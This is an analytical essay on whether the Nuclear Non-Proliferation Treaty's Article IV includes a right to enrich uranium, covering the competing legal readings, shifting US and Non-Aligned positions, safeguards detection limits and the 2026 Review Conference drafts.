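Ford was less restrained once he had left office. *Obama's chance to set things straight on Nuclear Technology Rights* (Ford, 2009) argues that the right covers nuclear energy itself, not every technology for producing it. His main reason is practical. Getting enough fissile material is the hardest part of making a simple bomb, so a general right to produce it would let every country come within a short step of a weapon while still complying with the treaty. He wanted governments to judge each technology by its proliferation risk. That could allow enrichment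 in some countries, but the treaty appoints nobody to decide which.

### The no-right reading

Sokolski treated the negotiating record as inconclusive in a 2010 study, but in a 2026 commentary, *Getting Iran's right to enrich wrong*, he argues firmly that enrichment falls outside Article IV. He writes that fuel-making brings a state so close to a bomb that even intrusive inspections could not reveal a diversion in time to stop it. He concludes that inspectors cannot safeguard fuel-making, so it should not count as "peaceful", and Article IV protects only peaceful activities.

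On this reading, a government with a perfect inspection record has no more right to enrich uranium than one that has hidden a plant, because the objection is to enrichment itself. Other states owe nothing to a government that wants to enrich, and may refuse it equipment and press it to close any plants it has built.

Sokolski attributes the argument to the Swedish, British and Burmese delegates in the treaty talks. He uses their warnings to explain why the amendments were rejected, but the warnings came before the amendments. The technical point does not depend on those warnings, and it is consistent with Wood and colleagues' doubts about timely detection.

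The reading is harder to reconcile with what states have accepted. Sokolski lists Japan, Brazil, Argentina, South Africa, the Netherlands and Germany as non-nuclear-weapon states that the United States and others have allowed to make nuclear fuel. If making nuclear fuel cannot be peaceful, their programmes fall outside Article IV just as Iran's does. He proposes that NPT members should not help any additional non-nuclear-weapon state to enrich or reprocess, but he does not ask these countries to stop. His proposal is a policy for the future, and it could be defended without any claim about what the treaty has meant since 1968.

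### Washington's changing position

American officials have used parts of the permission, conditional and no-right readings at different times. In 1968 Foster included safeguarded enrichment in his list of permitted activities. In 2005 Ford spoke of the treaty's silence on enrichment and of its conditions, and said President George W. Bush wanted to limit transfers of enrichment and reprocessing equipment to compliant states that already had full-scale, working plants. Ford later complained that an Energy Department publication had "inexplicably endorsed" Iran's legal interpretation, and that a State Department clarification to Congress in late 2007 had added to the confusion.

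In 2009, President Obama and his secretary of state conceded less than many listeners thought. In Prague that April, Obama spoke of a right to "access peaceful power without increasing the risks of proliferation". In Cairo in June, he spoke of access to peaceful nuclear power for countries that comply with the treaty. Ford, who disliked the conciliatory tone, pointed out that neither phrase mentions making fuel. A country can have access to nuclear power by buying its fuel abroad.

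In July, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton told Iran on American television that it had no right to "the full enrichment and reprocessing cycle under your control". Security Council resolutions at the time required Iran to suspend enrichment, so her statement, though it sounds like the no-right reading, would have been correct even if Article IV gave every other party a right to enrich. Ford called it both correct and evasive.

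The bluntest American statement of 2026 is ambiguous in the same way. Sokolski reports that on 29 April Yeaw called Iran's "inalienable right" to enrich uranium "imaginary". He could have meant that no non-nuclear-weapon state has such a right, or that Iran has lost whatever right it had. His main speech that day accused Iran of a "flagrant violation of Article III", which is closer to the conditional reading because it concerns Iran's conduct. The word "imaginary" is not in the text of that speech, but he may have used it in one of the replies that delegations exchanged during the debate. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The 2026 NPT Review Conference*, reports that these replies included clashes over enrichment rights.

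Two weeks later, according to Sokolski, President Trump declared that Iran could enrich after a moratorium, though he had previously insisted that it end enrichment altogether. The administration had also reached an understanding with Saudi Arabia in November 2025 on safeguards for sensitive nuclear co-operation, including enrichment. Neither step recognises a right to enrich, since a government can tolerate what it says it could refuse. But both are hard to reconcile with the view that enrichment can never be peaceful.

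### Why the two blocs do not hold together

The dispute is only partly one between developing states that defend enrichment and Western states that oppose it. The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) supports Iran on the scope of the right. Its *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), delivered on 4 May, affirms a "sovereign right to develop the full national fuel cycle". A full fuel cycle for ordinary power reactors includes enrichment, although the statement never uses the word. Iran's 2024 paper cites earlier NAM language to the same effect.

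The NAM does not adopt the rest of Iran's position. In its statement, it does not ask that a state accused of breaking its safeguards agreement still be allowed to exercise its rights in full. It expresses "full confidence" in the IAEA's impartiality, five days after Najafi accused the safeguards system of bias, though it also warns states against politicising the agency. It objects to "undue" export restrictions, which leaves open the possibility that some might be justified.

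The group's working papers show a similar balance. The Non-Aligned Movement's *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2025), quoted in Pandey's *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right’* (2026), ties a state's fuel-cycle policy to its "rights and obligations under the Treaty", while the Iranian paper of March 2026, which Pandey also quotes, calls for the right to be upheld "without any condition". The movement's firmest common demand is procedural, that decisions on multilateral arrangements for the fuel cycle require consensus. Its *Safeguards* (2025) opens with a complaint about "unilaterally imposed prescriptions".

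NAM members also disagree about Iran. The NAM nominated Iran as a vice-president of the 2026 conference, and the United Arab Emirates, a NAM member, joined the United States and Australia in objecting. The Emirates, Chile, Nigeria and the Philippines also belong to the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a diplomatic group that includes Japan, Germany and the Netherlands. The group's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026) carries all their names.

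Countries with their own enrichment programmes also disagree. Argentina told the conference that Iran had neither co-operated fully with the IAEA nor shown that its programme was peaceful. Brazil complained that the treaty had reached "a critical point of imbalance and selectivity" and opposed the illegal use of force to enforce non-proliferation. Japan, criticised by China, defended its programme by pointing to exceptionally strict safeguards and to the IAEA's conclusion that all its material remained in peaceful use.

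Several states that might enrich uranium next are American partners. Besides Saudi Arabia, Sokolski names Turkey, which rejected an American request to renounce fuel-making. The United Arab Emirates renounced it in a 2009 agreement with the United States, but may ask to renegotiate if a neighbour gets better terms.

China supports the right in general but doubts Japan's exercise of it. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) calls peaceful nuclear energy an inalienable right of all countries and opposes non-proliferation measures that impede it. The paper also says that nobody may carry out proliferation "under the pretext" of peaceful use, and it demands stronger international supervision of Japan because of a "severe imbalance" between the country's supply of nuclear material and its needs. Elbahtimy reports that China called Japan a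 "nuclear threshold state" and said its plutonium stockpile was far larger than civilian purposes require.

China's argument about Japan closely resembles the Western argument about Iran's uranium, that a stockpile without an obvious civilian use justifies suspicion and extra scrutiny. The cases differ because the IAEA has found Iran, but not Japan, in breach of its safeguards agreement. Still, China, like the United States, is more willing to attach conditions to a rival's programme than to a friend's.

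Russia's position is similarly mixed. Its envoy to the IAEA, Mikhail Ulyanov, dismissed an American call for Iran to abandon its nuclear programme and affirmed Tehran's "inalienable right" to pursue it, according to Press TV's *Russia dismisses US call for Iran to abandon ‘inalienable right’* (2026). Russia also built Iran's power reactor at Bushehr, supplied its fuel, and is building large reactors in Turkey and Egypt. It would lose business if its customers learned to enrich their own fuel, so it has a commercial reason to hope that few states exercise the right, even if it defends that right in principle.

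### The charge of discrimination

The complaint that the system favours nuclear "haves" over "have-nots" covers several inequalities. The oldest is the treaty's division between the five nuclear-weapon states and everyone else, which Iran and the NAM say has lasted because the five have not disarmed. The NAM also objects that some states outside the treaty have obtained nuclear materials and expertise from nuclear-weapon states, while developing countries inside it face export controls. Najafi made this complaint most sharply when he accused the United States and "a nuclear armed non-party", meaning Israel, of bombing the safeguarded facilities of a member.

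The inequality most relevant to enrichment is among the non-nuclear-weapon states, because some have enrichment plants and others face pressure never to build them. Pandey cites the argument that advanced industrial countries may in effect have a broader "inalienable right" than developing ones. This complaint has a basis in Article IV, which includes the words "without discrimination".

Ford answered in 2005 that states complying with Articles II and III would face "no real or imagined discrimination". He said they would have reliable access to fuel at reasonable prices, and that more than 170 parties had already decided they did not need enrichment or reprocessing. Any state can indeed meet a condition based on compliance, and Iran's record gives other states a reason to treat it differently from Japan.

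But Bush's proposal required a state to be compliant and to already have a full-scale, working plant before it could receive enrichment equipment. A country with a spotless record but no plant would have failed that test because it had started too late. Reliable fuel would reduce this disadvantage but not remove it, since the country would still depend on suppliers that didn't need it in return.

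Sokolski's proposal to refuse help to "additional" enrichers has the same weakness. He tries to limit this weakness by urging Washington to demand at least as much of Saudi Arabia as it does of Iran. That would treat the two newcomers alike, but neither would have the enrichment programs that Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil would keep.

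## Which reading does treaty law support?

Treaty law best supports reading the right to enrich as a permission. A non-nuclear-weapon state may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under safeguards because the NPT does not forbid it. The law gives much weaker support to the claims that other states must supply the technology or must not try to stop its use.

### What kind of right

In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld showed that lawyers were using the word "right" for several different legal relationships. People have a liberty to do something if they have no duty not to do it. They have a claim-right only if someone else owes them a duty. Two shopkeepers are at liberty to win the same customer, and neither has to let the other succeed. Once the customer pays one of them for a coat, the customer has a claim-right to it, and that shopkeeper has a duty to hand it over.

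A "right to enrich" could mean any of three things, and different words of Article IV bear on each.

| What the state claims | Kind of right | Words that bear on it | Duty it would put on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| It may enrich | Liberty | "research, production and use", "peaceful purposes", "in conformity with Articles I and II" | None |
| Others must not obstruct it | Claim-right | "inalienable", "without discrimination" | To refrain from some or all pressure |
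| Others must supply it | Claim-right | "undertake to facilitate", "fullest possible exchange", "in a position to do so" | To sell or share the technology |

The opening words of Article IV, "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting" the right, create what Hohfeld would call an immunity, meaning that others lack the legal power to change the holder's position. Governments cannot narrow the right by interpreting the NPT, but these words do not stop them from relying on other law.

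Ford, the former State Department official, makes a similar distinction without using Hohfeld's terms. In remarks at the Carnegie Endowment on Joyner's 2011 book about the treaty, he objects that Joyner argues that the right to peaceful use is unconditional and then treats suppliers' conditions as illegal. Even if Joyner is right about the liberty, a duty to supply needs a separate argument.

### The rules of interpretation

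Lawyers interpret treaties by the rules in Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 31, they start with the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They must also take account of any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means, and of later practice that establishes such an agreement. Under Article 32, they may turn to the drafting history to confirm the result, or to settle the meaning if the Article 31 steps leave it ambiguous or lead to an absurd result.

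The Vienna Convention came after the NPT and took effect only in 1980. But Stoiber (2003), in *The Evolution of NPT Review Conference Final Documents, 1975–2000*, treats the convention's rules as a statement of customary law, which applies even to states that have not joined it.

### Whether a state may enrich

Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to manufacture nuclear explosives, and in ordinary language, making reactor fuel is not manufacturing an explosive. Joyner adds the general principle, from the 1927 *Lotus* case, that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. Ford considers this the strongest part of Joyner's book.

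Ford's textual reply reads "production" narrowly, so that Article IV lets states study, generate and consume nuclear energy but does not cover making fuel. This is a natural reading, though Ford says only that it does not seem unreasonable. It would remove Article IV's protection for enrichment but would not make enrichment illegal.

The context favours the broader meaning. Article III applies safeguards to "special fissionable material", a legal term that includes enriched uranium, whether a facility is producing, processing or using it. It also allows exports of equipment for producing such material to non-nuclear-weapon states for peaceful purposes, if safeguards apply. The 1995 and 2010 conferences repeated this wording when they called for stricter conditions on new supply, according to documents reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. These export rules make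 it hard to argue that enrichment can never be peaceful under the treaty.

The treaty does not define "peaceful". The United States has long taken it to mean non-aggressive, which can include some military uses. In *What's Intent Got to Do with It?*, Jonas and Braunstein (2018) argue that the United States should stop classing two non-explosive materials with military uses as peaceful: depleted uranium, which goes into tank armour and armour-piercing shells, and fuel for naval reactors.

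Their argument matters for enrichment because some naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium, so a state could say it needs such uranium for submarines. On their view, Article IV would not protect that purpose, although Article II does not ban it. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement provides for this middle category of activities that are lawful but not protected by Article IV. It has a procedure for withdrawing material from inspection for a military use that the treaty does not forbid.

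Lawyers disagree more about the treaty's object and purpose. Joyner gives peaceful use the same weight as non-proliferation and disarmament. Ford answers that American diplomats invented the phrase "three pillars" in the 1980s to draw attention away from disarmament, and that the committee that drafted the treaty had instructions to deal with non-proliferation. The preamble gives Joyner's view some support, since it affirms that all parties should have the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology, including by-products of weapons development. In any case, a treaty's purpose can help an interpreter choose between meanings that its words allow, but it is a weak basis for adding a prohibition that the words do not contain.

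In 2010, Sokolski argued more narrowly that if the treaty exists to share benefits, it should not protect an activity that is both dangerous and unprofitable. But the word "benefits" appears in the preamble and in Article V, on peaceful explosions. Article IV, which protects research, production and use, does not mention benefits or require an activity to be profitable. A government may also have reasons other than price for wanting its own fuel supply.

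### What "in conformity" requires

Ford accuses Joyner of ignoring the last ten words of Article IV's first paragraph, "in conformity with Articles I and II of this Treaty". He regards them as a waiver by which states joining the NPT agreed to limit whatever freedom they had before, so a state that breaks either article can no longer rely on the *Lotus* principle. *Stalled Iran Nuclear Talks Highlight Divergent Interpretation* (Belyea, 2013), a Harvard International Law Journal post, lists this among the arguments open to Washington. Under this argument, Iran could not claim a right under Article IV if it had sought a weapon in breach of Article II.

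The treaty's wording clearly does not protect a weapons programme. It is less clear that a state with such a programme also loses its right to run a civilian plant. Grammatically, "in conformity" describes how a state may develop nuclear energy, so the condition applies to the activity. Ford can extend it to everything the state does only by reading it as a condition on who holds the right.

Goodman avoids this problem by treating a state's conduct as evidence of whether its enrichment is peaceful. Safeguards create a presumption that an activity is peaceful, but a state that diverts material or hides a plant can no longer rely on that presumption. Whether its enrichment is still lawful then depends on the prohibitions and duties in Articles I to III. This approach seems better because it lets governments draw conclusions from a state's record without inventing a rule that violators forfeit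 their right to enrich, though it does not specify how a state could regain their trust.

Eldon Greenberg, a lawyer who advised the Nuclear Control Institute, would presume that an activity is meant for weapons and breaches the treaty if the proliferation risk is great, the activity has no reasonable civilian justification, and it is not certain that safeguards would work. Jonas and Braunstein quote his test.

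Greenberg's test resembles the one Foster gave the Senate in 1968, since both infer purpose from facts. But Foster did not shift the burden of proof, and neither does the NPT. The safeguards condition is very easy to meet, because no inspection system offers certainty, so most cases would depend on the civilian justification. A state whose plant supplies many power reactors would pass, while one with few reactors and a large stock of uranium enriched to 60% would have much more to explain.

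Later practice also supports the liberty to enrich. Several non-nuclear-weapon states run uranium enrichment plants, which the other parties have generally treated as compatible with the treaty. Sokolski and Squassoni acknowledge that the United States accepted commercial enrichment in Europe, but they see this as a mistake that Washington need not repeat. Even if it was a mistake, decades of open acceptance are evidence under the Vienna rules of what the parties think the treaty allows.

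The drafting history does little to settle which reading is right. Jonas and Braunstein argue that the negotiators knew about enrichment and left it out on purpose, so that each side could present the result at home as a victory. Zhang Xinjun reaches a similar conclusion in *"Inalienable Right" of Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (2004), which describes how the United States moved from secrecy to promoting civilian nuclear energy while keeping its controls on enrichment technology. In his account, governments knew that the treaty's wording was vague and in places contradictory, argued over whether to clarify it, and chose to leave its obligations to develop over time.

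If that is correct, the negotiators had no shared intention about a right to enrich, so the drafting records cannot reveal one. But the deliberate vagueness is about how much the treaty protects enrichment, and a state that argues the treaty bans enrichment still has to show where it does so.

### Can inspectors safeguard a large plant?

The no-right reading and some versions of the conditional reading depend on the factual claim that inspectors cannot detect misuse of a large enrichment plant in time. In 2010 Sokolski wrote that the IAEA loses count of many bombs' worth of material each year at declared fuel-making plants. He cited weapons-usable material that had gone unaccounted for in Japan and Britain.

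An unsigned post on the blog Soldier of the Pen, *'Making nuclear fuel' under the NPT* (2025), defends the inspectors against Sokolski and Squassoni. It points out that safeguards are meant to detect and deter diversion, not to guarantee that it won't happen. Inspections are continuous, monthly, quarterly or yearly, depending on the material, and the post argues that this is often enough for governments to act before a state could build even a crude device.

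Material accounting is more accurate for enrichment than Sokolski's general complaint about fuel-making implies. The IAEA expects an error of about 0.2% of throughput at an enrichment plant, compared with about 1% for plutonium at a reprocessing plant, where operators measure dissolved used fuel. But the absolute error, in kilograms of material, grows with the size of the plant.

A plant that makes 20,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5% each year, enough for one large reactor, takes in about 1,630 kilograms of uranium-235 if its tails are at 0.3%. An error of 0.2% in that amount is about 3 kilograms. Inspectors can detect a loss 95% of the time, with false alarms only 5% of the time, if the loss is at least about 3.3 times the error, or 11 kilograms. The IAEA's "significant quantity" for low-enriched uranium, roughly the amount that could yield one bomb after further enrichment, contains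 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors could easily detect a loss of that size from the plant's accounts.

At a plant serving 20 reactors, the measurement error is 65 kilograms, and the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect is about 215 kilograms, nearly three significant quantities. Inspectors at a large commercial plant therefore need more than accounting. Seals, cameras and unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls might reveal how the material left.

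An operator could also use the plant itself to make weapons-grade uranium, and the main problem is how quickly they could do it. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. By Dirac's value function, producing that amount from 5% fuel, with tails at 0.3%, takes about 1,540 separative work units (SWU). The plant that serves one reactor performs about 144,000 SWU a year, or 394 a day.

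| Plant size | Smallest loss that accounts reliably reveal | Time to enrich one bomb's worth from 5% fuel |
|---|---|---|
| One large reactor | 11 kg of uranium-235 | About 4 days |
| 20 large reactors | 215 kg of uranium-235 | About 5 hours |

These times assume an ideal cascade, and rearranging the machines would add days or more. Even so, monthly inspections would often come too late. Continuous monitoring could raise the alarm almost at once, but governments would have very little time to respond before the material existed.

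The blog post and Sokolski partly disagree because they use different endpoints. The post counts the time until the state has a working weapon, and estimates cited by Holdren put the work after enrichment at between a month and a year for Iran. Sokolski is more concerned with when the state has the material. His endpoint is more cautious, since a state can move a few dozen kilograms of uranium to a secret workshop, and inspectors might never find it again.

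Stricter arrangements might work better than ordinary inspections. Goldston (2025), in *Can Commercial-Scale Uranium Enrichment Plants be Safeguarded?*, calls verification "very difficult" but thinks all states might still be able to enrich on a commercial scale under modified versions of the limits and monitoring in the 2015 agreement with Iran. His proposal includes restrictions on the plants themselves, so it does not show that ordinary inspections are enough.

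The factual claim is therefore largely right about timing for large plants under ordinary safeguards, but it does not make enrichment unlawful. Article III requires a state to accept safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA, but not to guarantee that they will always give enough warning. The additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, is voluntary, and the president of the 2010 conference described joining it as a state's "sovereign decision". The technical evidence is a good reason to negotiate stricter limits, but it does little to show that the NPT already imposes them.

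It also fits awkwardly with Greenberg's test. Large commercial plants are the hardest to safeguard by accounting but have the clearest civilian justification. A small plant in a country with hardly any reactors is easier to safeguard this way, but its purpose is more doubtful.

### What the review conferences agreed

Article IV requires the right to be exercised in conformity with Articles I and II. In a 1995 decision on principles and objectives, the parties added Article III, which covers safeguards, by referring to "articles I, II as well as III". The text reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *2000 NPT Review Conference Final Document* repeats the condition, and the Non-Aligned Movement used the same wording at its 2006 summit. This is good evidence that the parties connect the right with safeguards. Article III was already binding, so the addition changes little in practice, but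 it makes it harder to argue that a safeguards breach is irrelevant to Article IV.

The same paragraph of the 2000 document says that other states should respect each country's choices in peaceful nuclear energy and not jeopardise its "fuel-cycle policies". Stoiber traces the language about respecting choices to the 1980 conference, where importing countries were worried about suppliers' new export guidelines.

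The review section of the 2010 final document repeated the 2000 paragraph, but that section was the president's own account of the discussions, and the conference only took note of it. The conference did adopt Action 47, which likewise calls on parties to respect each country's choices and fuel-cycle policies, so Iran can cite a text that every party at the conference accepted.

Governments disagree about whether review conference documents bind them. Stoiber reports that in 2003 Cuba treated parts of the 2000 conference's document as binding on all parties, while the United States said it was not bound by every statement in it. Ford doubts that any conference document counts as an agreement on interpretation under the Vienna Convention, because he sees no sign that the diplomats thought they were writing one. He suspects they would have agreed on much less if they had.

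Both sides use these documents selectively. In 2010 Sokolski relied on the 2000 text for its condition about Article III, and Iran's 2024 working paper relies on it for the part about respecting countries' fuel-cycle choices. If the paragraph is evidence of what the treaty means, both the condition and the respect for fuel-cycle choices have to be taken into account.

Together, they fit the permission reading well. It would be odd for the parties to promise respect for fuel-cycle policies if they thought the treaty forbade most parties to make fuel. But a fuel-cycle policy can be a decision to buy fuel abroad, and the text does not mention enrichment. "Should be respected" is mild language for a legal duty. The paragraph also protects "each country's" choices, so a supplier can reply that refusing to export centrifuges is one of its own.

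### Whether others must supply the technology

Article IV's second paragraph does create a claim-right, because all parties undertake to facilitate exchange and those able to help must co-operate. But the duty is general, and Goodman reports that the United States made clear during the negotiations that the paragraph would not override export controls or intellectual property rights, or compel anyone to supply nuclear material or technology. Ford notes that Joyner himself writes only that the paragraph "arguably" requires supply on demand.

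Robert Zarate's argument concerns the supply of enrichment technology, although he presents it as a limit on the right to enrich. Jonas and Braunstein quote his view that Article IV excludes technology that could "assist, encourage or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make a bomb. Those words come from Article I, which binds the nuclear-weapon states. They give those states a reason to refuse to sell enrichment equipment, but they don't cover a country that builds centrifuges by itself. Zarate also widens the article from help that does assist a weapons programme to help that "could".

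Zhang argues that the parties have since accepted multilateral export controls. Developing states were unhappy with the controls in 1995, but they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, and suppliers agreed to be more open about their rules. Zhang infers from this that the parties agreed on how the controls fit with the "inalienable right". The extension is weak evidence of such an agreement, because states supported it for many reasons. On Zhang's own theory, interpretation of this kind comes close to amending the treaty, so it needs strong evidence of consent.

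The 2010 conference provides better evidence. Its Action 36 encourages states to use multilaterally negotiated guidelines when they develop their own export controls. Other actions call for the removal of "undue constraints inconsistent with the Treaty". The parties therefore accept export controls in principle but leave open which ones go too far. A supplier that refused all peaceful co-operation with a compliant state, including medical equipment and reactor parts, would have trouble defending its conduct under Article IV. A supplier that sold reactors and fuel but not centrifuges would have a much stronger case.

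### Whether others must not obstruct

The case for a duty not to obstruct a programme starts with the word "inalienable". Joyner and Roscini (2015), in *Is There Any Room for the Doctrine of Fundamental Rights of States*, compare it with the "inherent" right of self-defence in the UN Charter and argue that scholars have dismissed that adjective too quickly. Joyner (2016), in *Fundamental Rights of States in International Law, and the Right to Peaceful Nuclear Energy*, concludes that states have fundamental rights as independent legal principles. If the right to peaceful nuclear energy is one of them, it does not depend on the NPT, and other states might have duties that the NPT does not mention.

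"Inalienable" probably means that a state keeps its right even when it agrees not to use it. Taken literally, the word would stop even the state itself from giving the right up. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in its agreement with Washington, and Iran accepted a temporary ceiling on enrichment in 2015. On the literal reading, both agreements would have been void from the start, and neither government took that view.

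Diplomats have written an explicit duty of non-interference into other documents. The UN General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations, which Joyner and Roscini quote, gives every state an "inalienable right" to choose its political and economic system "without interference in any form by another State". Article IV also calls its right "inalienable" but doesn't include the phrase about interference.

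Iran has a better argument under the same declaration, which says that no state may use economic or political measures to coerce another into subordinating the exercise of its sovereign rights. If enrichment is a sovereign right, sanctions meant to end it could violate that rule. But in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice declined to treat a trade embargo and cuts in aid as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. Ordinary economic pressure is therefore hard to challenge unless it breaks a specific commitment.

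A binding UN Security Council resolution can restrict enrichment even if Article IV protects it. Belyea points out that Article IV says only that nothing "in this Treaty" affects the right, and that obligations under the UN Charter prevail over those under other treaties. The Council makes binding decisions by adopting resolutions, so Belyea goes too far in suggesting that agreement among its permanent members in talks with Iran might have a similar effect.

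The law restricts military attack more clearly than any other form of obstruction. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and the 2010 conference called on all states to respect a 2009 IAEA decision against attacks on nuclear installations. This protection covers both power reactors and centrifuge plants, whether or not there is a right to enrich.

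The hardest case is one where a few governments, acting without the Security Council, sanction a safeguarded plant in a state with a clean record but leave similar plants elsewhere alone. That state could appeal to the treaty's words "without discrimination". The governments could reply that those words describe how the NPT applies to its parties and do not require them to trade with everyone on the same terms. The text allows either reading, and the parties have never agreed on one.

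## Who could settle the meaning, and why has nobody done so?

The NPT has no court or committee to interpret it. Several bodies could still give an answer on enrichment that governments would have to take seriously, but most either lack the power to rule on Article IV or need the consent of the governments that disagree about it. The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion without that consent, but it has never asked about enrichment.

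### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. Many treaties include a clause accepting it in advance for disputes about the treaty, but the NPT does not. Some governments have also made general declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s, while Nicaragua was suing it, and Iran's 2023 declaration covers only disputes about state immunity.

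Iran has gone to the Court when another treaty allowed it to. In 2018 it sued the United States over renewed sanctions, using the disputes clause in the two countries' 1955 treaty of friendship. Later that year the United States announced that it was leaving the treaty.

In 2014 the Marshall Islands tried to enforce a different part of the NPT by suing nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and in 2016 the Court dismissed those three cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. After decades of public argument over enrichment, a state suing over it could show a dispute more easily, but it would still need an opponent that had agreed to be sued.

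An advisory opinion avoids that problem. The General Assembly or the Security Council may ask the Court any legal question, and the IAEA may ask those that arise in its own work. The answer does not bind anyone, but governments and other courts give it great weight. The Court already interpreted the NPT this way in 1996, when, answering a General Assembly question about the legality of nuclear weapons, it found that Article VI requires states to bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion and not merely to hold them. Iran's Foreign Ministry cites that opinion as confirming a binding obligation.

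The Non-Aligned Movement has about 120 of the UN's 193 members, so it could probably pass a request about Article IV by itself. The request would not need American, British or Iranian consent.

### The IAEA and arbitration

The IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states, can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement. It can then demand compliance, suspend the agency's assistance to the state and report the case to the Security Council. The Director General reports the inspectors' findings to the Board, but the Board decides whether they show a breach. Neither has authority to interpret the NPT, to which the agency is not a party.

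The Board passed its most recent finding against Iran in June 2025 by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Iran told the 2026 review conference that the vote was narrow and politically motivated, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026). Barely more than half of the Board supported the finding, although very few members voted against it. The finding was about Iran's duties to declare material and co-operate with inspectors, so even if the Board had cleared Iran completely, it would not have decided whether Article IV includes enrichment.

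Unlike the NPT, the standard safeguards agreement has a way to force a dispute to a binding decision. If negotiation fails, either the state or the IAEA may demand a tribunal of three arbitrators. Each side names one, and those two choose the third. If one side names nobody within 30 days, the other can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint that arbitrator.

Iran could not use this procedure against the United States, because the only parties to Iran's safeguards agreement are Iran and the IAEA. The agreement also excludes some disputes from arbitration, including any over a Board finding that the agency cannot verify that material has stayed in peaceful use. A state could raise Article IV only indirectly, for example by arguing that excessive inspections at its enrichment plant broke the agency's promise not to hamper the state's technological development. The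 tribunal would then decide what inspectors may do, and other governments could still oppose the plant. No state appears to have tried this.

### Amending the treaty

The parties could amend Article IV to list enrichment as a right or as an exception. Any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the 191 parties (64) can require a conference to consider it. Approval takes a majority of all parties (96), including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA Board when the proposal is circulated. A majority that meets the same conditions must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect, and even then it binds only the parties that have ratified it.

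The IAEA's statute reserves seats on the Board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, so Germany and Japan, which both have enrichment plants, are regularly on it. As Board members, they could each block an amendment against enrichment. The United States could block one in favour of it, and Iran could decline to ratify a restriction that everyone else accepted. The parties have never amended the NPT.

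Proposing an amendment would also be awkward for anyone who claims that the text is already clear. A government that proposed adding a right to enrich would be admitting that the treaty might not already contain one. In October 2026 Iran's envoy told the General Assembly that no state can rewrite the treaty, according to Press TV's *No state can rewrite NPT to undermine Tehran’s right to nuclear energy* (2026).

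### The review conference

The parties have the best claim to explain what their treaty means, and the Vienna rules require interpreters to consider any later agreement between them about its meaning. In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded that a decision by a conference of parties can count as such an agreement if it expresses agreement in substance on what the treaty means, whatever form the decision takes. A plain sentence about enrichment in a conference's final document would have a good chance of qualifying.

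The conference works by consensus, so any party there can block that sentence. The rules allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but the outvoted states could say they never agreed to it.

The 2026 conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May under Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the UN. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that he circulated a first draft of the outcome document in the second week, whereas the 2022 conference had no comparable draft until its last week. The draft was revised four times, and the UN calls the last revision CRP.2/Rev.4, although some observers call it CRP.4.

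| Draft | Date in May | Length | What it included on Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP.2, the "zero draft" | 6 | 91 operative paragraphs | Concern about the IAEA Board's finding of non-compliance, and about attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities |
| Rev.1 | 13 | 14 pages | Support for a diplomatic solution, and a call for co-operation over undeclared material; no mention of the attacks on Iran |
| Rev.2 | 17 | 93 operative paragraphs | Still supported a diplomatic solution |
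| Rev.3 | 21 | 45 operative paragraphs | A new statement that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons |
| Rev.4 | 22 | 8 pages | The same statement, in a paragraph still in brackets because governments had not agreed on it |

### What the drafts did with Article IV

The conference's third main committee discussed Article IV as it went through the zero draft's paragraphs on peaceful use. Britain made the most direct attempt to settle the dispute. Its delegate said the NPT "does not confer a standalone right to uranium enrichment" or to reprocessing, because the right in Article IV depends on conformity with Articles I and II, and asked for the outcome document to reflect this.

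Iran replied that the treaty sets no numerical limit on enrichment, so enriching uranium to 60% is not in itself prohibited. It also rejected any conditions on peaceful use.

The two statements conflict less than they appear to. Britain denied an "automatic entitlement" to sensitive technology, which is compatible with a state enriching uranium lawfully if no rule forbids it. Iran is right about the 60% level, but this shows only that the treaty has no rule against that level, which would not oblige other states to give Iran anything. They mainly disagree about conditions. Iran claims there are none, which is hard to reconcile with the words "in conformity with Articles I and II". But those words do not support Britain's conclusion either, since a state can enrich uranium without breaching either article.

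Other delegations pushed for different changes to the text. Cameroon proposed that any measure limiting the right be justified under the treaty and periodically reviewed by the parties. It also wanted the conference to affirm that no arrangement outside the treaty may diminish the right. China called for removing excessive restrictions on nuclear co-operation. Norway and Canada objected to the end of paragraph 24, which called for eliminating "undue constraints". Canada argued that export controls are not undue constraints, and Norway wanted the sentence deleted. Both objected even though the parties had adopted the same phrase by consensus in 2010.

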